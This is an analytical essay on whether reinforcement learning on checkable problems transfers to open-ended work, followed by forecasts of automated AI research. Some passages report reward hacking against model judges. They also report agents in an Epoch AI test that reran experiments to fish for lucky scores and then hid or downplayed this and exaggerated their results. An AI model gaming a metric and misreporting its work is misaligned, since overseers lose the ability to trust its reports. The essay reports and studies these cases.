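In Shan Yang's study, models trained almost entirely on mathematics also became more reliable in physics. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 open models that did well in mathematics and found that most had not carried their gains over to other fields. The training method best predicted whether they did. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually improved in other fields too, while those trained by imitation often got worse at ordinary tasks.

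The researchers then trained a Qwen base model with 14 billion weights on mathematics alone. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model and Google's Gemma on problems from the same collection. The table gives scores in percent before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
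|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Medicine (HEAD-QA) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

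The planning scores show how easily such a test can mislead. The same model scored 10.7% before training in one study and 54.3% in the other, but about 66% after training in both. Most of the larger gain must therefore come from how the researchers posed or graded the questions. That gain also inflates Huan and colleagues' summary figure, which is the average percentage gain on other tests divided by the average percentage gain in mathematics. They report about 80% for reasoning tests outside mathematics, but recalculating the figure from their scores without the planning test gives about 15%.

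Some skill still transfers. In science, programming, planning and medicine, the gains are largest for the model that learned the most mathematics and smallest for Gemma, which learned hardly any. Three training runs are too few to establish a rule, but Gemma's poor results may mean that it had little new skill to transfer. Cheng and colleagues' version of the medical test could hardly have shown better reasoning, because they took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability without letting it write anything first.

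Huan and colleagues also trained the Qwen model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, which did more harm. Its AIME score rose to 52.0%, but its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. Distillation can extend what a small model solves in mathematics, but it can also damage other abilities.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a theory in which a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training on a problem changes how often the model chooses each strategy, and the change spreads to other tasks that the model represents similarly. With one training problem, the rule for each strategy is

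new weight = old weight × (growth in training)^c

Growth is the factor by which training multiplied the strategy's probability on the training problem, and c measures how much the two tasks overlap. The new weights are rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose training raises strategy A from 20% to 80% and lowers strategy B from 80% to 20%, so the growth factors are 4 and 1/4. On another task, the model used to choose each strategy half the time. It will now choose A 80% of the time if c is 0.5, and 94% if c is 1. This helps if A works on the other task and hurts if only B does.

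Training on mathematics can help a model solve other kinds of problems that it couldn't solve before. Cheng and colleagues tested a Qwen base model on BoxNet puzzles, and it solved 34% of them within 1,024 attempts. It solved 51% after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, and 67% after training on both mathematics and programming. This is evidence that training can extend a model's abilities through transfer, rather than only adding tasks one at a time.

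However, BoxNet and every test in the table have answer keys, so they show only whether skill carries over from one checkable subject to another. Neither team tested legal work or creative writing.

### When a learned strategy disappears

Skill sometimes fails to carry over even when the subject, the format and the way answers are checked stay the same. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) uses the task of working backward from a function's output to inputs that could have produced it. In a simplified example, the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, so 304 and 859 both produce 304. Given that output, a model can *derive* the possible inputs by noting that 3 comes from 3 or 8, 0 from 0 or 5, and 4 from 4 or 9. It can also *enumerate*, trying whole strings until one works. A random guess succeeds about once in 125 tries for three digits, but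 only about once in 10 million for ten.

Pang and Wang trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 18 functions. Each problem gave the function's code and an output of 4 to 6 digits, and asked for two inputs. The model scored about 90% on six new functions and used derivation in 85% of its answers. Its accuracy stayed above 80% on problems asking for three to six inputs. But it used derivation less than half the time on three harder sets, and its accuracy fell to 6% on functions that change the string's length. It usually failed by enumerating until it ran out of space.

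The model had learned the right strategy but didn't use it where it mattered most. A simple classifier could predict better than chance which strategy the model would use, based on its internal activity at the start of its reasoning. The model had not yet analyzed the function at that point, so its choice seems to have been partly habitual.

Pang and Wang made half of the training problems less like the hard ones by using functions with only one possible input for each output. This nearly doubled the use of derivation on the harder sets and greatly improved accuracy. Their explanation is that lucky guesses are rarer when only one answer is right, so training rewards derivation more clearly. When these problems made up three quarters of the training, the model used derivation even more often but was less accurate, partly because it had less practice at finding several answers.

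The mixed training also carried over better to mathematics. Average accuracy on six sets of competition and university-level problems was 35.1% before training, 35.9% after the original training and 39.8% after the mixed training. The difference is suggestive at best, since two of the sets have only 30 problems each.

A program checked every answer in these experiments, so the collapse cannot be due to a lack of checking. The same cause may account for some of the gap between mathematics and open-ended work. If so, better-chosen checkable problems might reduce that gap.

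### Work without an answer key

Researchers have tested open-ended work much less. *R2-Write* (April 2026) still described the value of long reasoning for open-ended writing as largely unexplored.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares models trained on mathematics, web or chat prompts and rewarded either for matching a reference answer or for a high score from a second model. A model trained on chat without reference answers scored 79.2% on MATH-500, while one trained on checked mathematics problems scored 79.8%. Most of the improvement came from fewer reasoning errors, not better formatting. Training on open-ended requests improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did, so the two kinds of skill are evidently not separate.

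Good mathematical reasoning did not guarantee good open-ended answers. Models with nearly the same accuracy on checkable problems scored from 29.9% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model. Some of the spread may reflect the judge model's preferences rather than the quality of the answers.

Kapoor and colleagues base their claim about a chasm partly on a more demanding test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down each paper's central question. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments to write its own paper on each question. The researchers graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one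 paper 2 points out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both.

The agents did all the engineering without help, and they proposed directions much like those the researchers had taken. But they abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and they spent less than half of the $3,000. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times, and the reviewers raised many of the objections the researchers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went wrong in much the same ways.

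This is good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 could not do such research alone, but weaker evidence of a *growing* chasm, since two questions tested at one time cannot show a trend. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The graders' coauthors disagreed about why the agents fell short, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought they had settled on an approach too early and could not use criticism.

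That disagreement matters for what training could fix. Settling too early is a habit, and models had shown a similar one in the ARC-AGI-3 games that spring, when they kept acting on a wrong first guess. Within months, later models had mostly overcome it in those games. But a wrong guess in a game becomes apparent after a few moves, while an experiment on a badly chosen dataset can run without errors and never reveal the mistake.

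### Supplying a check where none exists

One way to reward work that has no single right answer is to score it against written criteria. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might require that an answer ask how long the pain has lasted, advise emergency care for certain symptoms, and avoid a drug that would be dangerous for this patient. A second model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share met. Specific criteria are easier to judge than overall quality, but anything the doctor left off the list doesn't affect the reward. An answer can also meet a criterion without solving the problem behind it, much as the research agents answered criticism with caveats.

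Another way is to turn open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, so that a program can check the model's choice. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) compares this with the usual method, in which a second model learns from people's preferences and then scores answers. A distilled Qwen model with 14 billion weights averaged 32.7 on seven tests before training. The usual method raised this to 37.5, and multiple-choice training raised it to 40.8. On a creative writing test, the model's score rose from 55.6 to 69.5 with the usual method and to 75.7 with multiple-choice training, so practice in choosing between answers apparently helped the model write them. For an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, which did not write long chains of thought, multiple-choice training beat the usual method by only half a point.

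*Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) uses no rewards. It starts from texts known to be good and works backward to reasoning that could plausibly have produced them. A model can then learn from that reasoning. This method needs no judge, but it is a form of imitation, and the good texts must already exist.

### Teaching scientific taste

The most ambitious attempt was to train models in the judgment that the research agents seemed to lack. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to recognize and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. The team trained one model to judge ideas and another to propose them.

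The judge was trained to predict which of two papers had more citations. The training data consisted of 720,341 pairs drawn from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, and one had significantly more citations than the other. The judge read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one, earning a reward of 1 for the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. Using citations this way turns a question of taste into a checkable problem, and the training is otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning.

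A Qwen model with 30 billion weights improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. It also improved from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training period, so it was not just recalling which papers had become famous. Tong and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and required consistent choices. If a pair counts only when both choices are right, random guessing would score 25%. The smallest untrained model scored 5.3%, which suggests that it usually chose by position or gave no usable answer. Part of its rise to 61.9% therefore came from correcting that behavior.

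The second model read a paper's title and abstract and proposed a follow-up idea. These ideas had no citations, so the trained judge supplied the reward. The model wrote several ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. If there were four ideas, one that beat two of the other three got 0.67. In one example, the model was given *The Invisible Leash?*, the study by Wu and colleagues that found more losses than gains in ProRL, and proposed a bonus for promising attempts that depart from what the base model would probably write.

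Tong and colleagues report that an ensemble of judges preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's. This result is weaker than the one on the judge's accuracy, which was measured against what thousands of researchers cited, whereas the quality of the ideas was assessed by further judgments about text. Citations are also an imperfect measure of taste. In one published example, the judge picked a paper partly on the grounds that optimization algorithms stay relevant longer than methods for preparing data. That is a sensible prediction about popularity, but it has little to do with whether the paper is right, which nobody can tell from an abstract.

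### Learning to please the judge

A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to raise them without giving better answers, which is a form of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues list known biases of model judges, including favoring answers the judge itself wrote and answers in a certain position.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Asking people about every answer would have been too expensive, so a large scoring model stood in for people's true preferences. The researchers trained smaller judges on its choices, then trained a language model to please a smaller judge. That judge's score kept rising, while the score from the stand-in rose, peaked and fell. It roughly followed

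true score = d × (α − β × log d)

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the judge. If α is three times β, the true score peaks at a d of about 7 and is back where it started at about 20. Larger judges allowed more improvement before the decline.

The multiple-choice experiments may include a milder case. With one set of preference data, the usual method raised the 14-billion-weight model's creative writing score from 55.6 to 63.8 but lowered its score on instructions that a program can check from 72.6 to 67.3. Both scores rose with another set of data, so the drop is avoidable.

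The model that proposes research ideas has the same risk. Its judge learned from abstracts of finished papers, which had results to report. An invented abstract can claim any result, and the judge cannot check whether the experiment would work. If several judges prefer the model's ideas, the preference is less likely to come from the quirks of one judge, but it could still come from a weakness they all share. A better test would be for researchers to carry out ideas from the trained and untrained models without knowing which model each idea came from, though the citations that the judge learned to predict would take years to arrive.

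## What each view implies for the limits of capability

If training on checkable answers only makes a model more reliable on problems it can sometimes solve, it should stop helping once the model solves them every time. If training can also teach it to solve problems it never could before, the limit depends on what practice tasks developers can build. And if models can combine skills freely, there may be no fixed limit. These views lead to different expectations about larger models and about how soon AI could take over AI research. Current forecasts of when that could happen differ by many years.

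### Three ceilings

If training only deepens existing abilities, the limit is what the base model can solve in many attempts. In the training run by Yue and colleagues, the base model solved 10% of the test problems with one attempt and 69% with 256. Perfect deepening would raise single-attempt accuracy to 69% and no further. This limit is not exact, since a million attempts would solve some more problems. But a model learns nothing from failures alone, so it would need about a million attempts to start learning a problem that it solves once in a million. Entering a new field would require new pre-training text, because the base model's methods come from the text it was pre-trained on.

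This ceiling can still be very high. A model that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time will finish a 69-step task on half its attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will finish a 693-step task half the time. If each step takes a minute, deepening has lengthened the tasks it can finish half the time from about an hour to more than eleven. The less reliable model would have finished the longer task about once in a thousand attempts, so it could already use the method. Rapid growth in the length of tasks that agents complete is therefore compatible with every view in this debate.

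Small models have learned tasks they had always failed, but mostly with the help of partial credit, easier related tasks or a few worked solutions. If large models need the same help, the cost of building graded tasks limits what they can learn. Companies already buy such tasks, and the blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts the industry that supplies them at $10 billion. An expert in cross-border buyouts, for example, might design a simulated office with documents, a spreadsheet and criteria for success. At $1 million per level, building ten levels of difficulty for each of a thousand fields would also cost $10 billion.

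In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) doubts that anyone could complete such a list. He recalls a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel points out that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that most jobs involve a hundred small judgments a day that depend on the workplace. If a million workplaces each needed their own training tasks, $10 billion would leave $10,000 for each. AI agents may lower the cost, since invertedpassion says they speed up every part of the process, including the interviews with experts, but they would not help much where nobody knows how to score progress.

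If skills combine freely, a model can in principle reach any method built from its basic skills, and is limited only by the search for the right combination. That search stays manageable in Barzilai and colleagues' favorable cases, but it could take impractically long on other problems, so a model with no fixed ceiling won't necessarily find every method soon.

| | Training only deepens | Training extends under known conditions | Skills combine freely |
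|---|---|---|---|
| What limits a trained model | What its base model can reach in an affordable number of attempts | The cost of building and scoring graded tasks | The cost of searching through combinations |
| What a new field requires | Its own pre-training text | Some pre-training text and a series of tasks from easy to hard | Any basic skills the model still lacks |
| What a larger base model adds | A higher ceiling | A higher starting point on each series of tasks | Many more possible combinations |

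Even if one model's ability has a ceiling, many copies of it can achieve more. Google DeepMind's June 2026 paper *From AGI to ASI* argues that superintelligence could arrive even if no model ever surpassed human ability, as long as computing power kept growing. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, 1,000 copies multiplying tenfold each year would become 100 million in five years. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, about 100 of them would solve it. But copies of one model share its gaps, so if one copy had no chance, none of them would solve it. More copies therefore help most where deepening also works, on problems that the model occasionally solves and whose solutions a program can recognize.

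### What larger base models should add

Developers could distinguish between these views by applying the same reinforcement learning to base models of several sizes, using tasks that every base model failed in a very large number of attempts. If training only improves familiar kinds of reasoning, models of every size should keep failing. If learning new kinds depends on practice that gets gradually harder, models of every size should improve where the developers supplied suitable tasks, and larger models should need fewer easy ones. If models can combine skills freely, gains should grow faster than expected from size alone, because doubling the number of skills makes 16 times as many sequences of four.

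The public evidence cannot settle this, since outsiders have run such comparisons only on models with up to 32 billion weights. For leading models, Patel cites one estimate by Toby Ord, based on benchmark charts for OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain like that between two generations of GPT. We would expect such a large requirement if models were near a ceiling, but also if good practice tasks were scarce, since training on problems that a model always solves or always fails wastes computing power.

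### Whether deepening could be enough

Even if training only deepens the kinds of reasoning a model already has, models might get past that limit by finding a training method that teaches new kinds. Much of AI research looks checkable, because a program can train a small model with a new method and measure the result. Deepening makes models better at checkable work, so they might eventually become good enough researchers to find such a method.

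There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times, possibly because the earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low, which would exaggerate their later growth.

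Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative," according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look fast.

If the estimate is right, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units without extra growth in computing power, methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments.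 In a simple model that weights the two equally,

speed of finding methods = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the speed with the same computing power takes nine times the labor. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. But in May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

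The square root in this formula implies that faster work always helps, but by less and less. METR's Thomas Kwa considers the opposite case, in which every result needs a fixed amount of work other than coding. If that work takes up half of researchers' time, even instant coding could only double their output. METR did not observe any bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

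All of this acceleration could come from familiar work, such as writing code and running experiments. Finding a new training method is harder, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether models can do it. The research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a better way to train models after pre-training. It compared their results with a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither Sol nor Fable had seen.

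On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. The method seems to have come from earlier work that Sol already knew. Fable's method brought no improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable said it did "purely to fish for better checkpoints." In their reports, the agents hid this or mentioned it only in passing. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still did not match its gain, so carrying out an idea was an obstacle as well as coming up with one.

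The standard was severe, because researchers publish the ideas that work, and most people given the same 3,000 hours would probably not have found this one either. Owen and Bye also think that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Still, an exact score was not a reliable check on the research, because an agent could raise it by repetition.

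A deeper objection is that the limit may lie where research is hardest to check. If models reason poorly about work that has no answer key, researchers have no reliable way to measure whether a new method helps with such work. A small experiment also doesn't show whether a method will help in a full training run. Models could therefore become excellent at improving scores on existing tests without finding a way past the limit. Patel makes a related objection to the hope that automated researchers will discover how to learn from experience. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's basic learning abilities could solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century.

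A commenter on Patel's essay replied that models would only have to speed up the usual process of research, with people still supplying much of the judgment. If the missing discovery is 5 to 15 years away at the present pace, the commenter argued, faster research could cut the wait to one to three years. That would take roughly a fivefold speed-up. METR's estimate is a twofold speed-up, which would still leave a wait of two and a half to seven and a half years. Deepening alone could therefore bring the discovery closer, but how much closer depends on whether the speed-up keeps growing.

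### How Ruthenis's forecasts turned out

In March 2025, Ruthenis made specific forecasts based on his view of ability as scattered points, and most of those forecasts can now be checked against events.

| Forecast in *A Bear Case* | What had happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 would be an even smaller step than GPT-4.5 | Faster progress in 2025 than before, without a very large jump | Mostly wrong |
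| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring nothing fundamental | GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games that GPT-5.5 could not | Wrong for GPT-6 |
| Reinforcement learning would not carry over well beyond easily checked fields | Some skill carried over, but agents still did poor open-ended research | Partly right |
| Models would fail outside the settings they had trained for | Near-perfect scores on hidden games, but not on ordinary office work | Mixed |
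| Agents would keep breaking down as tasks grew longer | Agents could finish some research tasks lasting days | Wrong about the pace |
| Longer chains of thought would not "solve" mathematics | Several famous problems solved, others still open | Right as worded |
| AI would not produce paradigm shifts, even in checkable fields | New constructions, but no new theory | Undecided |
| Reports of AI making discoveries alone would prove misleading | Computer-checked proofs of open problems | Wrong in mathematics |
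| Models would mainly be tools, with no autonomous "10x engineers" by the 2030s | People still directed the research | Holding so far |
| Present methods would not lead to general human-level AI | No agreement that it had arrived | Not yet due |

The evidence on Ruthenis's forecast for GPT-5 is mixed. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that the length of software tasks agents can complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. This counts against Ruthenis, who expected steep diminishing returns, but he was right that GPT-5 would not be a dramatic leap. His forecast for GPT-6 is harder to score than the table suggests, because he was thinking of models that improved through vastly more pre-training, and much of GPT-6's improvement may have come from reinforcement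 learning.

The forecast about unfamiliar settings had the most uneven results. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, the best models went from struggling at the card game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch also gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet do its staff's jobs. This contrast fits an explanation based on checkability better than one based on scattered points, because a game ends in a win or a loss, while a draft article gives no such signal.

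Ruthenis said in 2025 that agents were still as bad as in the days of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had an "automated research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But agents remained unreliable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs the company's models.

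Ruthenis also mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, but added that it might take years. That prediction allows for nearly every outcome, so it shouldn't be scored. His skepticism about reported discoveries was wrong in mathematics, where the proofs are correct. It was justified in Epoch's test, where the agents exaggerated both their results and their originality in their reports.

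He added that his other forecasts might not hold if mathematics were solved. He never defined "solved," but on any strict reading it hasn't happened, since OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it received in the October release. Whether solving mathematics would undermine his other forecasts depends on why models became so good at it. If they learned a general way to find new arguments, his forecasts for other fields should fail too. If the main reason is that mathematics can be checked exactly, as the intermediate view holds, then it could be solved completely and his forecasts about law or management could still hold.

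RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (June 2025) more cautiously predicted that AI's part in scientific discoveries would stay ambiguous for several years, with experts disagreeing over credit and importance. The proofs of 2026 came sooner than this implied, and nobody doubts that AI contributed to them. But the commentary also described a more demanding test, whether an idea makes a person say "I get it now" and then build on it. Mathematicians had only begun to understand and build on the largest AI proofs in this way.

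### Current forecasts and what they assume

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the fastest progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

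They used several methods, including these:

| Method | Predicted arrival of the superhuman researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research work that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the group's older model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

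Research taste here means skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. The forecasts treat it as a quantity that rises with general capability. They depend on taste continuing to improve at roughly the present rate, whether training deepens familiar kinds of reasoning or adds new ones. The February date usually depends on models having matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. Owen and Bye's agents fell well short of a good researcher that autumn, although the companies have stronger models that outsiders cannot test. METR's evidence influenced the update most, but it comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If taste improves more slowly than performance on such tasks, the forecast dates are too early.

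The group's dates have moved a good deal. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that, as of July, measured progress was at about 75% of the pace in the group's *AI 2027* scenario. Four months later, the group calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even its most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Changing a forecast after a surprise is reasonable, but a surprise this large also suggests that nobody has a dependable model of how research speeds up.

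In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that humans remained involved even though AI was automating some of the work. According to Decrypt's October article on the report, a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The report describes only the present, but it supports the assumption that progress depends on the parts of research that people still do.

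A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He also thought that full self-improvement was still far away, although agents by then controlled part of the lab's computing budget and chose experiments to run with it (Faisal, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, 2026). These statements are compatible if AI has sped up many parts of the work without yet changing the overall rate much. Anthropic may also be further along, or its measurements may make its progress look greater.

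OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so the plan depends on models getting better at those parts of the work.

Patel's forecast is the slowest and rests on the most definite assumption about new reasoning. He thinks current training adds skills one at a time, and that models still lack the ability to learn on the job from a few corrections, as a new employee does. In December 2025 he expected the companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He also argued that if models could already learn like people, companies would not be paying experts to build practice tasks for every program and profession.

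The commenter on his essay suggested two ways around this. A model trained in enough different settings might learn from notes and its own recent experience without changing its weights, which resembles what GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Alternatively, thousands of copies could collect experience in their jobs and send it back for the next round of training. This second system might need a thousand times as many examples as a person and still learn a new job faster, but it would fail at tasks that nobody can attempt thousands of times, such as winning a war.

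Patel's other evidence was AI companies' revenue, which he estimated in late 2025 at about one ten-thousandth of what he would expect if their models could do the work of office staff. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Closing the gap would take about eight years at the 2024 rate and about four and a half at the 2026 rate. Growth that fast is unlikely to last so long, and Patel expected revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 from models that still could not do every office job.
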